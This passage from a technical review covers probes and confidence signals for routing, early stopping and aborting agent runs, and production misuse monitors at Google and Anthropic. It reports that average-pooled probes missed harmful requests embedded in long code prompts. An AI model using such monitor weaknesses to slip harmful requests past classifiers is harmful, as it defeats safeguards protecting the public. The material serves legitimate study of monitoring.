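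Liu and colleagues judged passages by combining two measurements. The first is the similarity between the model's final hidden states as it answers and the parts of the passage that received the most attention. The second is how much the feed-forward updates change the next-token distribution. They treat a large change as a sign that the model is using its own memory. They rescaled the second measurement and subtracted it from the first, so a high score suggests that the answer relies on the passage.

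Averaged over four models, the score was higher for the correct passage than for the altered one in 79.2% of pairs, and higher than for the unrelated one in 84.3%. Asking the models for their confidence gave 21.4% and 78.6% at best. The 21.4% is far below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because models often stated the same confidence for both passages and the test counted ties as failures, which exaggerates the gap between the two methods.

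This score can help a service choose between passages it has already retrieved, but it cannot predict before a search whether one is needed. To decide whether to search, a service could estimate whether the model's unaided answer is right. For Llama 3 8B on trivia, a classifier on the hidden state at the first answer token predicted this correctly 75.9% of the time, compared with 78.9% for asking the model about its answer and 69.9% for always predicting "correct". On multiple-choice questions, the classifier did better than asking the model. It was right 74.4% of the time, while asking was no better than always predicting "correct".

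### Routing by entropy

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should LLMs Reason?*, use only next-token entropy to choose between a direct answer, an ordinary response and step-by-step reasoning. The model starts an ordinary response, and the router records the entropy $H_i$ at each of the first 64 tokens. It then computes three numbers:

- $S$, the sum of the entropies.
- $V$, the rank correlation between a token's position and its entropy, which is negative when entropy falls.
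- $a$, the average squared change between neighbouring entropies divided by their variance, which is high when the sequence is jagged.

The router chooses step-by-step reasoning if $V < -ka$. It chooses a direct answer if $V > ka$, or if $V$ is positive and $S$ is above a threshold. In all other cases it chooses an ordinary response. For most models $k$ is 0.07. A sequence in random order has $a$ close to 2, which puts the boundaries near −0.14 and 0.14. A correlation of $V = -0.30$ would then lead to step-by-step reasoning. The rule is based on the observation that reasoning helped most on tasks where early entropy fell.

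One version uses a sample of 50 questions to choose a single mode for each benchmark. Over 15 benchmarks, Llama 3.2 3B reached 59.9% accuracy with 113 tokens per question, compared with 60.2% and 252 tokens when it always reasoned step by step. Llama 3.1 8B used 41% fewer tokens, and its accuracy was 0.8 points lower. These results show that early entropy can identify kinds of task that need reasoning, but not individual questions. A service with 50 labelled questions from each task could simply compare the three modes.

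Another version routes each question separately. Its highest reported accuracies are unrealistic because the system also generated a direct answer and used the correct answer to choose which of its two answers to keep. Without that step, accuracy was 1.7 to 4.9 points lower on the four models tested, and the router used 27% to 46% fewer tokens than step-by-step reasoning. With a trained router, Qwen2.5-32B used 31% fewer tokens and stayed within 0.7 points of full reasoning, while Qwen3-4B used 35% fewer and lost 3.3 points.

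Reading 64 tokens first can also use more tokens than it saves. On short arithmetic problems, Llama 3.2 3B used an average of 159 tokens per question with routing, compared with 116 when it always reasoned step by step.

Entropy is less useful when a model answers in a word or two. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) found that small models often gave such answers with a probability above 0.999 for every token, whether the answer was right or wrong. The entropy was close to zero in both cases, so no practical threshold could separate right answers from wrong ones. Xia and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring entropy while the model writes an ordinary response.

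Some systems route individual tokens instead of whole questions. R-Stitch, as described in *TokenRouter* (2026), switches from a small model to a large one when the small model's next-token entropy is high, and switches back when entropy is low.

### Filtering reasoning traces by token confidence

When a system samples several reasoning traces and takes a majority vote, it can save tokens by abandoning weak ones. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) introduced DeepConf, which discards traces with low token confidence before the vote or stops them while the model is still writing. Token confidence at position $t$ is

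$$c_t = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_t^{(j)},$$

where $p_t^{(1)}, \ldots, p_t^{(k)}$ are the $k$ highest next-token probabilities. A distribution concentrated on one token leaves tiny probabilities for the others, so $c_t$ is high. DeepConf averages $c_t$ over a moving window of 2,048 tokens and scores the trace by its lowest average.

*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) tested this score on 500 maths problems, using 16 traces per problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The table gives AUROC for separating correct from incorrect traces of the same problem.

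| Score | Competition maths | School maths |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConf's lowest average | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Preferring shorter traces | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf after removing the effect of length | 0.486 | 0.520 |

The score mostly measured trace length. The moving average has more chances to reach a low value in a longer trace, and slow drift in token confidence strengthens this effect. Within the same competition traces, the lowest average fell by 0.74 as the text grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. After Mallappa shuffled the tokens' confidence values to remove the drift, it fell by only 0.15. Length causes the same problem when choosing among traces by the path of their hidden states.

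Stopping traces early did no better than sampling fewer of them. With half the compute of 16 full traces, sampling fewer gave 90.0% accuracy on competition maths, compared with 88.4% for the best confidence-based rule. On school maths, the methods were within 0.6 points of each other. DeepConf's reported gains come from much larger models and harder problems, where the relation between length and correctness may differ.

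### Missing comparisons and unhelpful actions

Of these studies, only *LYNX* compares complete stopping decisions based on hidden states with decisions based on token probabilities. Xia and colleagues' main results include no controller that uses hidden states. Mallappa compares token confidence only with other output scores, length and smaller budgets.

The savings reported in different studies do not show which kind of controller is better, because they depend heavily on the task. Ashok and May saved 65% on classification, where a model can often answer without an explanation. On the school maths problems in Xia and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.2 3B was 74% accurate with step-by-step reasoning and 8% without it. A fair test would give both kinds of controller the same questions, labelled examples and possible actions, then compare their accuracy at the same total compute.

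An accurate warning is useful only if the action it triggers helps. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) paused a model's reasoning and had it propose several questions to ask a teacher, usually a copy of the same model. A probe used the final-layer hidden states before and after each question to predict how often the model would reach the right answer. If the lowest prediction was 0.6 or less, the model asked the question with the highest prediction and rewrote its latest step using the teacher's reply.

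The probe's predictions were reasonably accurate, but the questions were as likely to make a correct solution wrong as to correct a wrong one. With thinking mode off, Qwen3-14B's accuracy went from 96.0% to 95.4% on school maths and from 88.5% to 89.1% on competition maths, both within the margin of error. The probe predicted whether the model would succeed, but deciding whether to ask requires predicting how much a question would improve its chances. Training a controller to make that decision requires examples of the same problem attempted with and without the question.

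## Aborting agent runs and monitoring live services

A controller has more chances to act during an agent run than when a model answers a single question, because it can compute a new score after every action. Suppose an agent looking up a museum's opening year searches for a different museum with the same name. It may then read the wrong website, find the same date on another page and report it. Each later step looks sensible, but the run is unlikely to succeed unless the agent revisits its first search. The controller would save the most computation by stopping the run right after that search, but it would have more evidence if it waited.

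False alarms can also accumulate over repeated checks. If two checks each pass 98% of the runs that would have succeeded, 98% of those runs pass both when the checks stop the same runs, and 96% when they stop different ones. With six such checks, the range is 88% to 98%. Evaluating a controller therefore requires measuring how many of these runs pass the whole sequence.

### Aborting runs that are likely to fail

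In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a controller that checks an agent after each of its first six rounds of interaction. They tested three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters in two text environments. In TextCraft, the agent must make an item by following multi-step recipes, and in WebShop, it must find and buy a product that matches a request. Each combination of model and environment had 800 runs, with four or eight runs per task.

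For each round, a separate logistic regression probe uses the hidden state at the last token of the agent's action to predict whether the run will eventually fail. The controller aborts the run if the predicted risk exceeds that round's threshold. The probes that score a run were trained only on other tasks.

Each check has a recall budget, the minimum share of good runs that it must let through. Suppose $k$ of $n$ successful calibration runs pass a given threshold. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the true pass rate is the value of $p$ that solves

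$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j}=0.05.$$

If the true rate were $p$, a result of $k$ or more would occur only 5% of the time. The controller uses the strictest threshold whose bound meets the budget. With 100 successful calibration runs and a budget of 0.90, it may abort at most four, because aborting five would put the bound just below 0.90. A conformal threshold is less cautious. In a test with one check and a target of 0.95, it let through an average of only 93.3% of Llama 3.2 3B's good runs.

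The method then searches for the best way to divide the permitted losses among the six checks. Each check can have one of six budgets from 0.85 to 1, where 1 turns the check off. The method simulates the full sequence of checks on separate validation tasks for all 46,656 combinations. It keeps the one that saves the most tokens among those where the share of good runs surviving every check is at least two percentage points above the target.

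The table shows the share of generated tokens saved on test tasks. Recall here means the target share of good runs that pass all the checks.

| Environment and model | Six checks, 90% recall | Best single check, 90% recall | Six checks, 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.2% | 40.1% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft, Llama 3.2 3B | 34.7% | 22.0% | 17.2% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3% | 29.9% | 26.8% |
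| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 35.9% | 19.2% | 20.6% |
| WebShop, Llama 3.2 3B | 24.7% | 2.8% | 13.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9% | 8.3% | 41.5% |

Aborting a random tenth of runs after the first round would also keep 90% of the good ones, but would save slightly less than 10% of the tokens. All six sequences of checks did much better. Checking more than once helps because the signal appears at different times for different tasks and models. On TextCraft, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.86 after the first round. On WebShop, the AUROC of the probe for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.591 after the first round to 0.896 after the third.

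Ruan and colleagues also tested a scorer that used only the agent's visible behaviour. Its inputs were the average log-probability of the action's tokens, the same average over earlier rounds, the number of tokens, the length of the text so far and the number of earlier error messages. At 95% recall, it saved 9.9% of tokens for Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, compared with 41.6% for the probe. For Qwen2.5-7B on TextCraft, the figures were 24.8% and 42.2%. Adding the behavioural features to the hidden states gave no improvement.

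But these five features are a weak output-side baseline. They leave out the wording of the task and of the agent's actions, and what the model would say if asked whether it is on track. An item with a long recipe is probably hard for any agent, so a text classifier might predict many of the same failures. If the probe mainly detects hard tasks, a service would gain little by using the saved tokens to retry the same task. Ruan and colleagues measured the tokens saved but did not test retries.

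A third environment, ALFWorld, is a set of simulated household tasks. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded in 250 of 477 runs. With a 90% target, the controller saved 19.7% of the tokens and kept 89.1% of the successful runs, so it aborted about 27 of the 250 runs that would have succeeded. Qwen3-1.7B succeeded only 106 times, too few to justify many aborts, and the controller saved just 2% to 4% of the tokens.

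### How much data a guarantee needs

The search does not guarantee that the target will hold on new tasks. In one test on TextCraft with a target of 90%, recall fell below the target in 4 of 20 random splits. To get a guarantee, an operator can fix the controller after the search, run it on new tasks and compute the Clopper–Pearson bound once for the whole sequence. The number of combinations tried earlier does not matter, because the new tasks were not used to choose the controller.

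The bound is highest when the controller aborts none of the $n$ successful runs. The equation then reduces to $p^n = 0.05$, so

$$p = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

With 114 successes, this bound is about 0.974, so even a controller that never aborts a run cannot be certified for a higher target from that sample. If it aborts one of the 114, the bound falls to about 0.959. Certifying a target of 0.98 requires at least 149 successes, and 0.99 requires at least 299. At Qwen3-1.7B's success rate on ALFWorld, collecting 299 successes would take about 1,350 runs.

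The same limit applies to each check's threshold. In the main experiments, the calibration set held a fifth of the tasks, or about 160 runs, so a check with a budget of 0.99 could never abort a run. This helps explain why giving all six checks the same budget saved no tokens at 95% recall in any setting. Looser budgets lost too many good runs across the six checks, and there was too little data to support stricter ones.

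### Stable runs can be wrong

A controller could instead look for signs that an agent has settled on a course of action. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) tested whether hidden states reveal this. Llama-3.1-70B searched for and read documents to answer 100 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia articles, with ten runs per question. The researchers computed the average cosine similarity between the runs' hidden states at the fourth step. They compared this with the variation in the runs' length, measured as the standard deviation of the number of steps divided by the mean.

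Runs varied less on questions with more similar hidden states (correlation −0.35). The relationship also appeared in two other models, but for Llama it came entirely from the easy questions, where the correlation was −0.57, compared with −0.02 on the hard ones.

Overlap in the runs' retrieved text predicted stability better than hidden-state similarity did, with a correlation of −0.63. After Mehta and Datta controlled for this overlap, hidden-state similarity had no detectable relationship with stability. This is probably because runs that retrieve the same documents have similar inputs and therefore similar hidden states. To predict stability, a service can compare the retrieved documents directly.

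Similarity did not separate right answers from wrong ones. It averaged 0.903 for questions the agent usually got right and 0.932 for questions on which the agent usually repeated the same wrong answer, but the difference was not statistically significant. Probes trained to predict whether an individual run was correct had AUROCs between 0.34 and 0.56.

This is compatible with the success of Ruan and colleagues' probes because the two papers measure different things. Mehta and Datta's similarity score measures whether several runs have reached the same state, while an abort probe checks one run's state for signs of failure. An agent that always makes the same mistake has a high similarity score, but its states could still contain a sign of the mistake.

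Mehta and Datta's correctness probes probably failed for different reasons. All ten runs were right on 64 of the 100 questions and all ten were wrong on 23, so most questions offered no contrast between good and bad runs. The probes mostly had to learn which questions the agent could answer, and had only 100 examples. The kind of failure probably matters too. An agent in TextCraft or WebShop can fail by misunderstanding the task or repeating useless actions, which may affect its hidden states early, whereas an agent on HotpotQA can take sensible steps and still reach a wrong fact.

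A stability score can still help a service decide where to draw more samples. With three partial runs per question, a classifier based on hidden states distinguished stable questions from variable ones with an AUROC of 0.81. But making the agent more stable did not make it more accurate. Prompting it to commit to a strategy reduced the variation in run length by 28% compared with a neutral prompt of the same length. Accuracy was 90.8%, compared with 92.3% with neither prompt.

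### Screening requests to Gemini

The best-documented uses of probes in live services are to detect requests for dangerous help. These probes classify the content of a conversation rather than the model's own correctness, so a separate text classifier can do the same job. The main attraction of a probe is that it needs little extra compute.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model classify each prompt. Google DeepMind used the findings when it deployed misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. The researchers measured error rates on their own test sets and applied the probes only to prompts, not responses.

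Long prompts were the main difficulty. The ordinary long prompts in the tests averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly of computer code, and the harmful ones contained a short request surrounded by similar code. Except where noted, the probes were trained only on shorter prompts.

| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Harmful short prompts missed | Harmful long prompts missed |
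|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token average | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% |

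Averaging scores over all tokens fails because the harmless text outweighs the harmful request. If 100 tokens score 5 and the other 900,000 score −1, the average is still about −1. Taking the highest moving average avoids this, but a long prompt has many more places where harmless text can score high by chance. This method flagged about 1% of short ordinary prompts and 13.6% of long ones. Repeated checks on an agent accumulate false alarms in the same way.

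The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests learns how much weight $\alpha_j$ to give each token's score $v_j$. It computes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest one. With a single set of weights, the score is

$$\max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j}.$$

This kept both kinds of error low on long prompts, even though the training data contained none. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

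When harmful requests are rare, most of a probe's flags are false alarms even if its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful. At its error rates on short prompts, the selected probe would catch about 91 of them and flag about 7,000 harmless requests. Only 1.3% of its flags would be right, so refusing every flagged request would be a poor policy.

Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade that accepts the probe's decision when its score is very high or very low and sends the rest to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty was large. The selected probe still wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions, and Flash wrongly flagged 14.1%.

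### Probes for Claude

Anthropic has tested the same arrangement. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues describe an early experiment with prompts about biological weapons, in which linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model. The probes also missed harmful content in long prompts when they averaged over all tokens.

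*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5's hidden states scores each exchange throughout, including while the model writes its response. If the score passes a threshold, a text classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the text classifier's.

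The probe adds negligible computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The table compares the full system with three that use only text classifiers.

| System | Compute relative to the first system | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
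| Separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| A small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a text classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

During a one-month test on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the text classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents this as an 87% drop from the 0.38% reported for an earlier system. But the best system without a probe refused slightly less traffic, so the probe's clear benefit was reducing compute by a factor of eight.

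The probe also helped detect harmful responses. On about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had sought dangerous information, combining the probe with a text classifier missed fewer harmful responses than combining two text classifiers. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the text classifiers' scores than the classifiers' scores were with each other. This is evidence that the probe adds value beyond a strong text baseline, and many studies of correctness probes lack such evidence. However, the probe used the states of Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model than either text classifier. The gain may therefore come from a better representation of the text rather than from anything specific to the model that wrote the response.

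The paper calls the one-month test a "shadow deployment", which usually means that a system scores live traffic without acting on it, but Anthropic's summary calls it a deployment. Separately, Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was deploying probes to flag possible cyber misuse as Claude generates its responses. Axios, in *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), said real-time blocking of suspicious traffic might follow, and quoted the company's warning that this would inconvenience some legitimate security researchers.

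A service can also respond to a flag by sending the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. According to Anthropic, when a biology classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the service sends it to Opus 5, which has weaker biological capabilities. If the flag is a false alarm, the user still gets an answer, though from the weaker model.

### Flagging invented names and dates

Detecting factual errors in live text is harder, and the leading attempt is still experimental. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes. They obtained labels by having Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each such item in thousands of long answers. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. In a separate test, the labelling system found 80.6%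 of deliberately inserted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of unchanged items.

The probe scores each token, and an item's score is its highest token score. Obeso and colleagues also trained a version with LoRA, which adjusts the model along with the probe. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. The output-side column shows the best result among perplexity, entropy and semantic entropy.

| Text | Best output-side score | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
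|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| Long health answers | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| Trivia | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| Competition maths | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The probes kept their advantage on the health and maths questions, which came from two datasets they had not been trained on. The comparison still favours the probes, because they learned from about 25,000 labelled answers while the output-side scores used no labels. The advantage also depends on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, token entropy scored higher than the linear probe (0.938 against 0.918).

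The LoRA version caught 72% of invented items in long factual answers, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of real ones. In an answer with 32 real items and 8 invented ones, it would flag about six of the invented items and three of the real ones. Obeso and colleagues also used the scores to make models abstain on short factual questions. Reducing errors substantially this way meant losing about half of the correct answers, and they consider the method too unreliable for production.

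The probes do not seem to depend on privileged knowledge that a model has about its own text. When a probe on one model's states checked text written by another model, its AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on text the first model wrote. Most of the signal is therefore available to any capable model that processes the answer.

### Access, serving costs and retraining

Probes are mainly an option for whoever runs the model, such as Google, Anthropic or an operator of a model with downloadable weights. Customers of a closed model usually get only the text, sometimes with token probabilities. The cross-model results of Obeso and colleagues suggest that these customers could still detect invented entities by running the finished text through an open model and probing that model's states, though they would need to run a second model.

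Operators who do have access still need to extract the hidden states from the serving software. According to Ruan and colleagues, vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, can extract them from chosen layers during normal use. The documented method writes them to shared storage and requires operators to turn off chunked prefill, a feature that processes long prompts in pieces. Ruan and colleagues did not measure the effect on response time or cost, so the savings in time and money could be smaller than the savings in tokens.

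The amount of data depends on how many hidden states the probe needs. Each Llama-3.1-70B hidden state has 8,192 numbers and takes up about 16 kilobytes at two bytes per number. Storing one state per round for 20 rounds takes about a third of a megabyte, while storing one layer's states for every token of a million-token prompt would take about 16 gigabytes. A live probe can avoid this storage by updating a running score and discarding each state, but training often requires keeping them. Memory for long prompts was the main reason for the 22-fold training cost that Kramár and colleagues reported.

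For an agent monitor, Ruan and colleagues give the number of runs needed to recover the initial investment:

$$N = \frac{C_{\text{data}}}{s\bar{C} - C_{\text{mon}}}.$$

Here $C_{\text{data}}$ is the cost of collecting training runs and fitting the probes, $\bar{C}$ is the average cost of a run, $s$ is the share of that cost the monitor saves, and $C_{\text{mon}}$ is the cost of monitoring one run. Suppose $C_{\text{data}}$ equals the cost of 1,000 runs and monitoring costs 5% of a run. A monitor that saves 50% recovers $C_{\text{data}}$ after about 2,200 runs, while one that saves 10% takes 20,000. The formula leaves out the value of aborted runs that would have succeeded, which could exceed the value of the saved tokens.

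The operator may have to redo this calculation after a model update. The new model's hidden states may represent the same information along different directions, so the operator has to test the probe again and will often need to refit it, choose a new layer and reset the threshold. The signal may also be weaker, since its strength varies with architecture.

The labels are sometimes reusable. Whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack does not depend on which model receives it, so a developer can run the old labelled prompts through the new model and train on the resulting states. Labels for invented entities can also be reused. A probe for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model performed almost as well when trained on Llama 3.1 8B's answers as when trained on Mistral's own (AUROCs within 0.02). Records of an agent's successes and failures are less reusable, because a new model will succeed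 on different tasks. The operator needs new runs to train the probes and set their thresholds, and certifying 99% recall again would take at least another 299 successes.
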